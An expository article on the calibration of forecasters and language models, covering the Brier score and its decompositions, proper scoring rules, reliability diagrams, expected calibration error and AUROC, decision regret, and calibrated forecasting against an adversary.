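# Calibration of Forecasters and Language Models

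## What calibration means and how it is scored

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the predicted events happen. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it uses. The forecaster may be a meteorologist, a betting market, a medical risk formula, or a language model (a program trained to produce text) that states its confidence in its answers.

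The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. By 1920 American meteorologists were already comparing percentage forecasts of rain with the weather that followed. In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed what is now called the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid defined calibration by long-run proportions and proved a theorem about what consistent Bayesians must believe about their own calibration.

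If a calibrated forecaster says "70% chance of rain" on 100 different days, it will rain on about 70 of them. If each day had a 70% chance of rain, independently of the others, the number of rainy days would have a standard deviation of about 4.6, so 66 or 75 would be unremarkable, but 50 would be strong evidence that the forecaster is miscalibrated.

A single day can prove a rain forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. If the day stays dry, it may be one of the 30 or so dry days that the forecasts allowed for. If it rains, that is also consistent with a forecast of 40% or 95%. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a text in which the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, used to explain that a dry day does not make an 80% forecast wrong, because the forecast concerns the long run of days that receive an 80% forecast.

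### Two definitions

The definition for a sequence of events starts from counts. For each probability $p$ that the forecaster uses, let $n(p)$ be the number of times it uses $p$, and let $m(p)$ be the number of those occasions on which the event occurred. A perfectly calibrated record has $m(p) = p\,n(p)$ for every $p$. The cumulative calibration error adds up the departures from this:

$$\sum_p \left| m(p) - p\,n(p) \right|$$

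Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond* $T^{2/3}$, use this form to study forecasting one step at a time against an opponent. It measures error as a number of events. If it rains on 62 of the 100 days forecast at 70%, those days contribute $|62 - 70| = 8$. Because the absolute value is taken for each probability before summing, too much rain at one probability cannot cancel too little at another.

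A forecaster who says 61.3% exactly once adds 0.387 to the error if the event happens and 0.613 if it doesn't. Rarely used numbers like this are one reason people who estimate calibration from data usually group nearby forecasts into bins.

The other definition replaces the record with a population of cases. Each case has some features $X$ and an outcome $Y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the forecaster turns the features into a probability $f(X)$. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$ that it uses,

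$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = p) = p.$$

A forecaster is calibrated if the chance of the event, given a forecast of $p$, is $p$. Gopalan and Hu (2025) give an equivalent definition in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. A forecaster is calibrated exactly when an observer who sees only forecasts and outcomes cannot distinguish the real outcomes from tosses of coins weighted by the stated probabilities.

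They also use the choice of whether to carry an umbrella to show why calibration is useful. Suppose carrying one on a dry day means a loss of 0.1, and going without one on a wet day means a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the exact chance of rain would carry the umbrella whenever that chance was at least 10%. Someone who has only a forecast, but knows it is calibrated, should apply the same rule to the forecast. If the forecast is uncalibrated, the rule can fail. For example, if it rains on a quarter of the days with a 5% forecast, someone following the rule would go without an umbrella on those days, even though carrying one would lead to a smaller average loss.

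### The reliability diagram

Three hypothetical forecasters cover the same 500 days, 250 of them wet. Each forecaster uses five probabilities, each on 100 days, but they assign them to different days. The columns show how many of each 100 days were wet.

| Stated probability | Calibrated forecaster | Overconfident forecaster | Underconfident forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 25 | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 40 | 15 |
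| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70% | 70 | 60 | 85 |
| 90% | 90 | 75 | 98 |

A reliability diagram plots these numbers, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. The calibrated forecaster's five points lie on the diagonal. The overconfident forecaster's points form a line that is too flat, above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. It rains on a quarter of the days with a 10% forecast and on only three quarters of the days with a 90% forecast. The underconfident forecaster's line is too steep, since it almost always rains on days with a 90% forecast. The cumulative calibration errors for the three forecasters are 0, 50 and 46 events, respectively.

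Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reading such a plot horizontally, judging whether points are too far left or right rather than too high or too low, because the forecaster controls the stated probability but not the weather. An overconfident forecaster's points are too close to 0% or 100%, while an underconfident forecaster's are too close to the middle. For rare events, the middle of the scale is a poor reference point. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), writing about medical risk models in *Calibration*, count an estimate as too modest when it is too close to the overall frequency of the disease, which may be far below 50%.

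Overconfidence also differs from forecasting too much rain. If every point lies below the diagonal, all the probabilities are too high, including the small ones. The World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research calls this overforecasting. Real records tend not to fit a single pattern. Silva Filho and colleagues plot 123 rain forecasts that the meteorologist Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920. Most of his probabilities were slightly too low. For example, rain followed 8 of his 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%. His probabilities between 20% and 39% were very slightly too high. In a group of 15 forecasts, one wet day more or less moves the point by almost seven percentage points, so the gap for any single group is weak evidence of miscalibration.

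### Right on average, wrong at each value

The base rate is the overall frequency of the event among the cases forecast. In the invented table it is 50%, and each of the three forecasters also has a mean forecast of 50%, so all three are calibrated on average. Comparing these averages alone cannot distinguish the overconfident forecaster from the calibrated one, because errors at the low and high ends cancel in the mean.

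In medicine, the check on the average is called calibration-in-the-large. It is a weak check, but failing it can change how many patients are selected for treatment. Van Calster and colleagues compare two formulas that estimate the ten-year risk of heart disease, QRISK2 and a version of the Framingham score, on the records of two million British patients. The two formulas ranked patients by risk about equally well, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and the Framingham version overestimated risk. As a result, at the usual treatment threshold of 20% estimated risk, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the Framingham version 206.

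At the opposite extreme, they describe a standard they call "utopic", under which the stated risk is correct for every combination of a patient's characteristics. Ordinary calibration lies between the two extremes. It requires the observed frequency to match the stated risk at each value, but patients who share a value may still differ from one another.

### The Brier score and honest forecasts

Brier's concern in 1950 was that scoring systems were distorting forecasts. A forecaster who knew how the Weather Bureau would mark the work could raise the mark by "hedging", that is, by issuing something other than what he believed. Brier wanted a score that would give nobody a reason to do this. In its usual modern form, for $N$ forecasts $p_i$ with outcomes $y_i$ coded 0 or 1, the Brier score is the mean squared difference

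$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice the modern ones and range from 0 to 2. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's scale, while always forecasting the base rate of 30% would have scored 0.42.

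The score does what Brier wanted. Suppose the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is $q$ and reports $p$. The score that the forecaster expects is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, only when $p = q$.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so it is infinite if that probability was zero. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with the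 first general description of proper scoring rules, in 1956.

A small change can make a proper scoring rule improper. Using the absolute difference $|p - y|$ instead of the squared difference makes the expected score $q + p(1 - 2q)$, which is linear in $p$. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain ($q = 0.7$) then does best by reporting 100%.

The cumulative calibration error is not proper either. A forecaster who has given a 70% chance of rain on ten days, eight of them wet, has an error of $8 - 7 = 1$ event. If the forecaster is now sure that tomorrow will be dry, an honest forecast of 0% would leave the error at 1, but saying 70% again would reduce it to $8 - 7.7 = 0.3$. Dawid noted that a forecaster might "cheat" in this way, to a limited extent, to make the record look better. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) traces the early interest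 in calibration to the incentive it gives for honest prediction, but that incentive comes from proper scores.

A forecaster can have a better Brier score than another and still be worse calibrated. In the invented table, the calibrated forecaster scores 0.170, the overconfident one 0.234 and the underconfident one 0.120. The underconfident forecaster has the best score despite a calibration error of 46 events, because its forecasts separate wet days from dry ones much more sharply. The Brier score combines calibration with this separation, and it can be split into parts that measure each.

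### Questions with several answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, "calibrated" can mean several things. Silva Filho and colleagues use the standard exercise of assigning an iris to one of three species. Suppose a program gives 70% to setosa, 10% to versicolor and 20% to virginica. Full calibration requires that, of all the flowers given this forecast, 70% are setosa, 10% versicolor and 20% virginica. Calibration of the top answer is much weaker, requiring only that top answers given a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. If the flowers given this forecast were really 70% setosa, 20% versicolor and 10% virginica, the program could still pass the top-answer test, but it would mislead anyone who relied on its second choice.

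Full calibration is the better guarantee, but it is almost impossible to test. With probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth, a yes-or-no question allows 11 different forecasts and a question with five answers allows 1,001, and each forecast needs enough cases of its own. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) puts the practical limit at four or five answers. It proposes a modestly stronger version of the top-answer test, in which the program's confidence must match how often it is right for each top answer separately. A program that is always 80% confident, and is right on 90% of its "yes" answers and 70% of an equal number of "no" answers, passes the ordinary top-answer test but fails the stronger one.

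The choice also changes how a reliability diagram looks. The favourite's probability is rarely low, so the left side of the plot is nearly empty, and overconfidence usually appears as points below the diagonal.

### Calibrated on which cases?

Every definition above counts outcomes over some set of cases, and a forecaster can be calibrated on one set and badly off on another. If half of the 100 days forecast at 70% were in winter and half in summer, with rain on 45 of the winter days and 25 of the summer days, the forecasts would be perfectly calibrated over the year. But they would be too low for winter, when it rained on 90% of the days, and too high for summer, when it rained on 50%.

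Two calibrated forecasters can give different chances of rain for the same day. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, one forecaster says 30% every day. Another looks at the morning sky and says 60% when it is cloudy, and rain does follow 60% of cloudy mornings. Gopalan and Hu point out that the two forecasts don't contradict each other, because the first is an average over all days and the second is an average over cloudy days.

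Dawid thought it an advantage of calibration that nobody has to say what a day's true probability of rain is. That probability could be defined as the frequency of rain over all days that are alike in every relevant respect, but he doubted that forecasters would agree on which days those are. He instead let a critic pick almost any test set of days and compare the average forecast for those days with how often it rained. The critic must decide whether to include a day before its outcome is known; otherwise he could pick only the dry days and make even a good forecaster look badly calibrated.

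The same point limits what calibration can tell us about an individual. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) examines the claim that a given risk score "means the same thing" for everyone if the scores are calibrated within each racial group. It argues that calibration within groups gives frequencies for narrower groups, but not any one person's probability unless the groups cover every way of classifying that person. A stronger requirement, multicalibration, asks for matching frequencies within each of a large collection of overlapping subgroups, which someone has to choose. It would catch the problem in Gopalan and Hu's example of a disease model that is calibrated for the population but wrong for the few patients with a particular medical history.

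Calibration can also fail when a forecaster moves to new cases. Van Calster and colleagues report on a model for coronary artery disease, built from 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the disease. Its estimates for 4,888 patients in Innsbruck were too high overall and too extreme, even though 44% of those patients had the disease and one might therefore have expected the estimates to be too low. Refitting the model to the Innsbruck patients improved its calibration there.

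## Why calibrated forecasts can be uninformative

A forecaster who gives the base rate of rain as the forecast every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that calibrated forecasts are not hard to produce if they don't have to be informative. The Brier score can be split into one part that measures calibration and another that measures information.

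### Calibration plus refinement

Put all the days that received the same forecast $p$ into one group. As before, $n(p)$ is the number of days in the group, and $o(p)$ is the fraction of them that were wet. For a day with outcome $y$, the forecast error is

$$y - p = (y - o(p)) + (o(p) - p).$$

Now square both sides and average over the group. The cross term vanishes, because $y - o(p)$ averages zero within the group. The average of $(y - o(p))^2$ is the variance of a list of zeros and ones with mean $o(p)$, which is $o(p)(1 - o(p))$. Averaging over all the groups, weighted by their size, gives

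$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_p \frac{n(p)}{N}\,(o(p) - p)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_p \frac{n(p)}{N}\,o(p)(1 - o(p))}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

The Brier score has two parts, a calibration score and a refinement score, and lower is better for both. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has a calibration score of 0. The refinement score is the Brier score the forecaster would have had if they had replaced each probability they gave with how often the event happened when they gave that probability.

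Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. Forecaster A gives a 50% chance of rain every day. Forecaster B says 90% on 50 days, and it rains on 45 of them. B says 10% on the other 50, and it rains on 5 of them. Forecaster C says 100% whenever B says 90%, and 0% whenever B says 10%.

| Forecaster | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

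A has a single group, with a variance of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Each of B's groups has a variance of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. C has the same groups as B, so its refinement is the same, but each of its probabilities is off by 0.1, which adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to its Brier score. A is the least accurate of the three even though it is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is more than twice that of C, which is miscalibrated.

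Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, divide forecasting into two tasks, sorting days into bins and labelling each bin with a probability. B and C sort equally well, but C's labels are wrong. Labels are easy to correct in hindsight. Changing C's 100% to 90% and its 0% to 10% makes its forecasts the same as B's. Foster and Hart's "calibeating" is a way to get the same improvement while the forecasts are still coming in. Relabelling can't improve A's forecasts, because A has only one label and it is already right.

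They argue that expertise lies in how a forecaster sorts days into bins. Suppose rain in some region usually lasts exactly two days, so that it has a 90% chance of continuing after a dry day and then a wet one, and a 90% chance of stopping after two wet days. A forecaster who notices this can put these two kinds of day into separate bins, each with a variance of 0.09. If the weather were a series of fair coin tosses, there would be no pattern to notice, and in the long run every forecaster's refinement score would be about 0.25.

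### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts, which forecasters still use:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability is another name for the calibration score, so a higher reliability means worse calibration. Uncertainty is $\bar{o}(1 - \bar{o})$, where $\bar{o}$ is the base rate. Resolution is the weighted average of $(o(p) - \bar{o})^2$, which measures how far the groups' frequencies are from the base rate. Refinement is uncertainty minus resolution.

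*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2016) gives a much shorter derivation than Murphy's. It compares the Brier scores of three sets of forecasts: those the forecaster issued (C in the example), the same forecasts after recalibration (B), and a constant forecast of the base rate (A).

- Reliability is what C would gain from recalibration: $0.10 - 0.09 = 0.01$.
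- Resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts are than the base rate: $0.25 - 0.09 = 0.16$.
- Uncertainty is the score of the base rate itself: $0.25$.

So C's score is $0.01 - 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.10$. B's is $0 - 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.09$, and A's is $0 - 0 + 0.25 = 0.25$.

The uncertainty term depends only on the outcomes, so Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. In a desert where it rains on 5% of days, a forecaster who always says 5% has a Brier score of 0.0475. That is about half of B's score, even though the forecaster has no resolution.

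In a real example, Li, Li and Cong (2026, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*) asked language models for probabilities on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a betting market. For Anthropic's Claude Opus, they split the Brier score separately for events resolved by the end of 2024, which the model could have read about in training, and for events resolved from mid-2025 on.

| Part | Earlier events | Later events |
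|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

The model's Brier score and calibration were both better on the later events, but its resolution, the ability to separate events that would happen from those that would not, was worse. The later questions also had a more lopsided mix of answers, which made them easier for anyone who knew the base rate. The model's Brier score beat the base rate's by 0.026 on the earlier events and by 0.022 on the later ones, so its advantage did not grow. The error ranges for the earlier and later events overlap on both calibration and resolution, so the changes in both may be partly noise.

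The base rate is sometimes the wrong benchmark. Siegert examined forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, a period with a clear trend, using a score that extends the Brier score to quantities. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees when measured against the long-run distribution of temperatures, but only 0.043 degrees when measured against a simple projection from the previous summer. Almost half of their apparent information was therefore already available from the previous summer's temperature.

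Both splits work only when forecasts repeat. If a forecaster never gives the same probability twice, every group contains one day and has zero variance, so the entire Brier score counts as miscalibration. Analysts avoid this by pooling similar forecasts, but then the parts no longer add up exactly to the original Brier score.

### The same confidence every time

People who test language models usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the model's answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

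$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 300 right, and assigns each answer 30% confidence. All its answers fall into one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 30%, so its ECE is zero. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) uses nearly this example, and *CALIBER* (2026) warns that such a model can look well calibrated without indicating which answers are wrong. A user also couldn't have the model withhold its doubtful answers, because any confidence cutoff would keep every answer or none.

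This can also be a problem in training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a reward that penalised the squared error of its stated confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but it got no better at giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. The model kept using a few confidence values and mostly shifted between them until its average confidence matched its accuracy.

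The constant forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Perfect ranking gives 1, and constant confidence gives 0.5.

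For rain, the draw is one wet day and one dry day. B's record has $50 \times 50 = 2{,}500$ such pairs. The wet day had the higher forecast in 2,025 of them, the dry day did in 25, and the forecasts were equal in 450. B's AUROC is therefore $(2{,}025 + 225)/2{,}500 = 0.90$. C's is also 0.90, because C puts the days in the same order. A forecaster who said 2% whenever B said 90%, and 1% whenever B said 10%, would have the same AUROC, but a Brier score of about 0.48, almost twice as bad as A's.

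AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it doesn't measure calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticizes AUROC for this, since a model can inflate all its confidences by the same amount without changing its score. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) chose AUROC for the same reason, because the confidence that models report is often on the wrong scale even when it ranks answers well. Ranking matters most to a developer with enough past answers to correct the scale, but a user who sees "90%" on a single answer can't make that correction and needs the number to be calibrated already.

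AUROC and refinement also differ for a forecaster who reverses B's forecasts, saying 10% when B says 90% and 90% when B says 10%. This forecaster sorts events into the same bins as B and therefore has the same refinement score of 0.09, but their AUROC is 0.10 and their Brier score is 0.73. The refinement score is the same because it measures what a user could learn from the forecasts after working out what they mean.

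### Sharpness subject to calibration

A forecast is sharp if it is close to certainty. For a calibrated forecaster, sharpness and refinement are the same thing. If it rains on a fraction $p$ of the days with forecast $p$, the refinement score is the average of $p(1-p)$, which depends only on the forecasts. This average is 0.25 for A and 0.09 for B. For C it is 0, but C's actual refinement score is 0.09. C's forecasts are the sharpest of the three, but they are overconfident.

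Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. They studied forecasts that give a whole probability distribution for a quantity such as temperature or wind speed. The narrower the distribution, the sharper the forecast. The usual check was to see where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution. If the forecasts are right, a tenth of the outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of their distributions, a tenth in the next, and so on.

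A simulation showed how little a calibration check can reveal. On each of 10,000 days, the computer drew a mean from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with that mean and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew the day's mean and forecast the correct distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignored the day's mean and forecast the same distribution every day, with mean 0 and variance 2. Two others knew the day's mean but distorted their forecasts in ways that almost cancelled out over time. All four passed the check, even though the central 90% ranges were about 3.3 units wide for the ideal forecaster and about 4.7 for the climatological one.

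The two distorted forecasters would fail a stricter test that compared outcomes only among days with the same forecast. The climatological forecaster would pass even that test, so its weakness shows only in its lack of sharpness. Wallis objected in *Evaluating density forecasts* that the example has unrealistic features, but the comparison of A and B shows the same thing without a simulation.

Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that the sharpest calibrated forecast is the ideal one. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) reports that Tsyplakov proved a version of this in 2011, using the stricter kind of calibration, but doubted its practical value because it applies only to perfectly calibrated forecasts. Real forecasts are rarely perfectly calibrated. Someone who applied the principle literally to A and C would reject C for being off by ten percentage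 points and keep A, which has no resolution. Pohle instead proposes seeking high resolution and low miscalibration together, using a proper score to weigh one against the other. By the Brier score, C's resolution of 0.16 far outweighs its miscalibration of 0.01.

Pohle also found that professional economists' forecasts can become less informative while staying calibrated. The average forecasts of inflation and growth in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters showed no sign of miscalibration, but they were much less accurate for the next quarter than for the current one, entirely because of lower resolution. The next-quarter forecasts still clearly beat simple statistical projections, which suggests that the next quarter is hard for anyone to predict.

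### Acting on a forecast without regret

Calibration matters most when one person makes the forecast and another uses it. In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart (2021) describe a traveller who hears a rain forecast in an unfamiliar city. The locals may have learned from experience which forecasts call for an umbrella, but the traveller hasn't. If the forecasts are calibrated, the traveller can immediately apply a personal rule, such as carrying an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 20% for a cautious person, or perhaps above 99% for someone who likes the outdoors.

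They also describe a large online retailer whose old forecasting model was uncalibrated. The team that ordered stock had learned to buy more than it forecast. When the company switched to a neural network that was more accurate and also calibrated, it lost money until the team stopped buying extra.

Foster and Hart (2025) prove an exact version of the traveller's advantage in *Proper Calibeating*. For any decision whose payoff depends on the choice and the outcome, a follower treats the stated probability as true and picks the choice with the best expected payoff. Scoring each forecast by its follower's loss gives a proper scoring rule, because no forecast leads to better choices on average than the true probability. Like every proper score, including the Brier score, it splits into calibration plus refinement.

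The follower's regret is how much better they would have done, on average, with the best single choice for each forecast value, picked in hindsight. All the days forecast at 10% get one choice, all the days forecast at 90% get one, and so on. Foster and Hart proved that this regret equals the calibration score under the scoring rule that the decision creates.

The proof handles each group of days separately. In a group where the forecast was $p$ and it rained on a fraction $o(p)$ of the days, the best single choice in hindsight is the one that would be best if the chance of rain were $o(p)$. The follower made the choice that would be best if the chance were $p$. The difference between the average losses of these two choices is the group's contribution to both the regret and the calibration score.

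Suppose two people decide each day whether to carry an umbrella, and each loses 1 unit by carrying it. A hiker loses 5 units by getting wet, so the umbrella is worth carrying if the chance of rain is above 20%. A photographer with an unprotected camera loses 20 units by getting wet, so the threshold is 5%. The table gives each person's total loss over the 100 days if they trust each forecaster, with their total regret in brackets.

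| Forecaster | Hiker's cost (regret) | Photographer's cost (regret) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| B | 75 (0) | 100 (0) |
| C | 75 (0) | 150 (50) |

With A's forecasts, the hiker and the photographer both carry the umbrella every day. With B's, the hiker leaves it at home on the 50 days forecast at 10% and gets wet on five of them, for a total loss of $50 + 5 \times 5 = 75$. The photographer still carries it every day, because 10% is above the photographer's threshold of 5%.

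The photographer leaves the umbrella at home on the 50 days when C forecasts 0%. Rain on five of those days costs 100, whereas carrying the umbrella on all 50 would have cost 50. The regret is therefore 50 over 100 days, or 0.5 a day. The calibration score under the photographer's own scoring rule is also 0.5. At the true frequency of 10%, going without the umbrella costs $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ a day on average and carrying it costs 1. This difference applies to half of the days, so the score is $0.5 \times (2 - 1) = 0.5$. C's other forecast adds no regret, because the photographer carries the umbrella whether the probability is 100% or 90%.

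So the photographer does better with A, whose Brier score is 0.25, than with C, whose Brier score is 0.10. C's forecasts contain more information, but someone who takes them at face value can still be worse off. The hiker loses nothing from C's miscalibration, because 0% and 10% are on the same side of the hiker's threshold.

If a forecaster is calibrated in the long run, nobody whose possible losses are bounded is left with regret. The converse is also true. For forecasts that are only nearly calibrated, Foster and Hart show that regret is at most a constant times the square root of the ordinary calibration score, and that the constant grows with the stakes. Because of the square root, even a small score can allow substantial regret when the stakes are high. C's score of 0.01, for example, has a square root of 0.1.

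Having no regret doesn't guarantee a good result. The hiker has no regret with either A or B, but loses 100 with A and 75 with B. Regret compares the hiker's choices only with rules that pick one action for each stated probability. Because A always gives the same probability, the only alternatives are to take the same action every time.

The guarantee also applies only to decisions based on the forecast alone. In the earlier example of 100 days forecast at 70%, it rained on 45 of the 50 winter days but only 25 of the 50 summer days. Suppose carrying an umbrella has a loss of 3 per day and getting wet has a loss of 5. Carrying it every day gives a total loss of 300, and no other choice based on the forecast alone does better. Someone who also knows the season can leave the umbrella at home in summer, which reduces the total to $150 + 125 = 275$, even though the forecasts are calibrated.

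### When players forecast each other

The same reasoning applies when the outcome is another person's move in a game. In a correlated equilibrium, an umpire draws a combination of moves at random and privately tells each player their own move. No player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. For example, a driver who sees a green traffic light expects the cross traffic to stop, and a driver who sees red expects it to go.

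Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, showed that players can reach a correlated equilibrium without an umpire. Two players meet repeatedly, and each makes calibrated forecasts of the other's moves and plays a best reply to the forecast. Over time, the frequencies of the pairs of moves approach the set of correlated equilibria. In the rounds where a player chose a particular move, that move was a best reply to every forecast, so it was also a best reply to their average. Because the forecasts are calibrated, their average matches how often the opponent made each move in those rounds, so the player could not have gained by switching to another move in them.

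The result holds only if players break ties by a fixed rule. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player forecasts a 50% chance that the other will play heads, which makes both indifferent, and both break the tie by playing heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones. Both are perfectly calibrated, yet the same player wins every round, and the loser could win every round by playing the opposite side.

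Conversely, in almost every game, every correlated equilibrium can result from some set of calibrated forecasts. Calibration alone therefore does not guarantee that players reach a Nash equilibrium, the narrower kind in which they choose their moves independently. Foster and Vohra also proved that a player who chooses forecasts partly at random can make their calibration error shrink towards zero whatever the opponent does.

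## Calibrated forecasting against an adversary

A forecaster who randomizes can stay calibrated even against an opponent who tries to be hard to predict. The setting is a game of $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the forecaster names a probability of rain $p_t$, and an adversary picks an outcome $y_t$, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. The adversary wants to make the cumulative calibration error as large as possible and may pick any outcomes, so the weather need not be random and rain need not have a stable frequency. A method that works in this game also works on real weather, because the adversary could have picked any real sequence of wet and dry days.

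The forecaster succeeds if the cumulative calibration error becomes small relative to the number of rounds, $T$. Dividing this error by $T$ gives the average calibration error, which equals the ECE with a separate bin for each stated probability.

### Why a deterministic forecaster fails

In 1982 Dawid proved that a consistent Bayesian must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. He doubted, but did not rule out, that some set of starting beliefs could justify that certainty for every possible sequence of weather. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that no such beliefs exist. In Oakes's construction, the chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. For example, if the chance of rain is 80% whenever the forecast is 30%, a forecaster who keeps saying 30% will see rain on about 80% of those days.

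Dawid gave a simpler rule in the same year, which involves no chance at all. The adversary makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Suppose the forecaster has used the probability $p$ on $n(p)$ days. If $p$ is below 1/2, all of those days were wet, so the number of wet days exceeds the number forecast by $(1-p)\,n(p)$, which is more than half of $n(p)$. If $p$ is 1/2 or more, all of those days were dry, and the gap is $p\,n(p)$, which is at least half of $n(p)$. Adding up the gaps gives

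$$\text{cumulative calibration error} \;\ge\; \sum_p \tfrac{1}{2}\,n(p) = \frac{T}{2}.$$

A forecaster who says 50% every day has an error of exactly $T/2$, so no forecasting rule does better against this adversary than always saying 50%.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% chance of rain and then forecasts the frequency of rain so far. The first day is dry, so the next forecast is 0%, but the second day is wet. The forecast returns to 50%, and the third day is dry. If this pattern continues, the forecast is 50% before every dry day and below 50% (0%, 33%, 40%, 43% and so on) before every wet one. After 100 days, the cumulative error is about 51.5 events.

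Someone who pooled all the forecasts near 50% would find little wrong with this record, because about half of those days were wet. Deterministic forecasters can satisfy weaker standards, such as smooth calibration, that treat nearby forecasts as nearly the same. They fail under the ordinary definition because an adversary who knows their method and the record so far can calculate each forecast in advance.

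### What the adversary may see

A forecaster can remove the adversary's advantage by randomizing. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a randomized method whose expected average calibration error is below $\varepsilon$ against every adversary, once the number of rounds is large enough. The expectation is over the forecaster's random draws, since the outcomes need not be random.

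The theorem depends on what the adversary knows when choosing an outcome. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, set out the order of play in each round:

1. The forecaster settles on a set of possible forecasts and the chance of using each one.
2. The adversary sees these chances and decides how likely to make rain.
3. The forecaster draws the forecast, and the outcome is drawn at the same time.
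4. Both players see the forecast and the outcome.

The adversary therefore knows the method, all the earlier forecasts and outcomes, and the exact probability of each forecast the forecaster might give today. For example, they might know that the forecaster will say 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. The only thing they don't know is which of the two it will be.

If the adversary saw the draw, they could use Dawid's rule to force an error of at least $T/2$. Foster and Hart compare this with a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time is safe against an opponent who knows those chances, but not against one who sees the move first. So the theorem doesn't cover events that depend on the published forecast. For example, depositors may read a forecast of a bank run before deciding whether to withdraw their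 money.

The forecaster also can't avoid randomizing by announcing the average of the possible forecasts. In the example, always announcing the average, about 46.7%, would make the forecaster deterministic again. Mannor and Stoltz (2010), in *A Geometric Proof of Calibration*, explain why averaging is so different from randomizing. The error for a forecast of 46.7% goes into the record for 46.7% and doesn't offset earlier errors at 40% or 50%.

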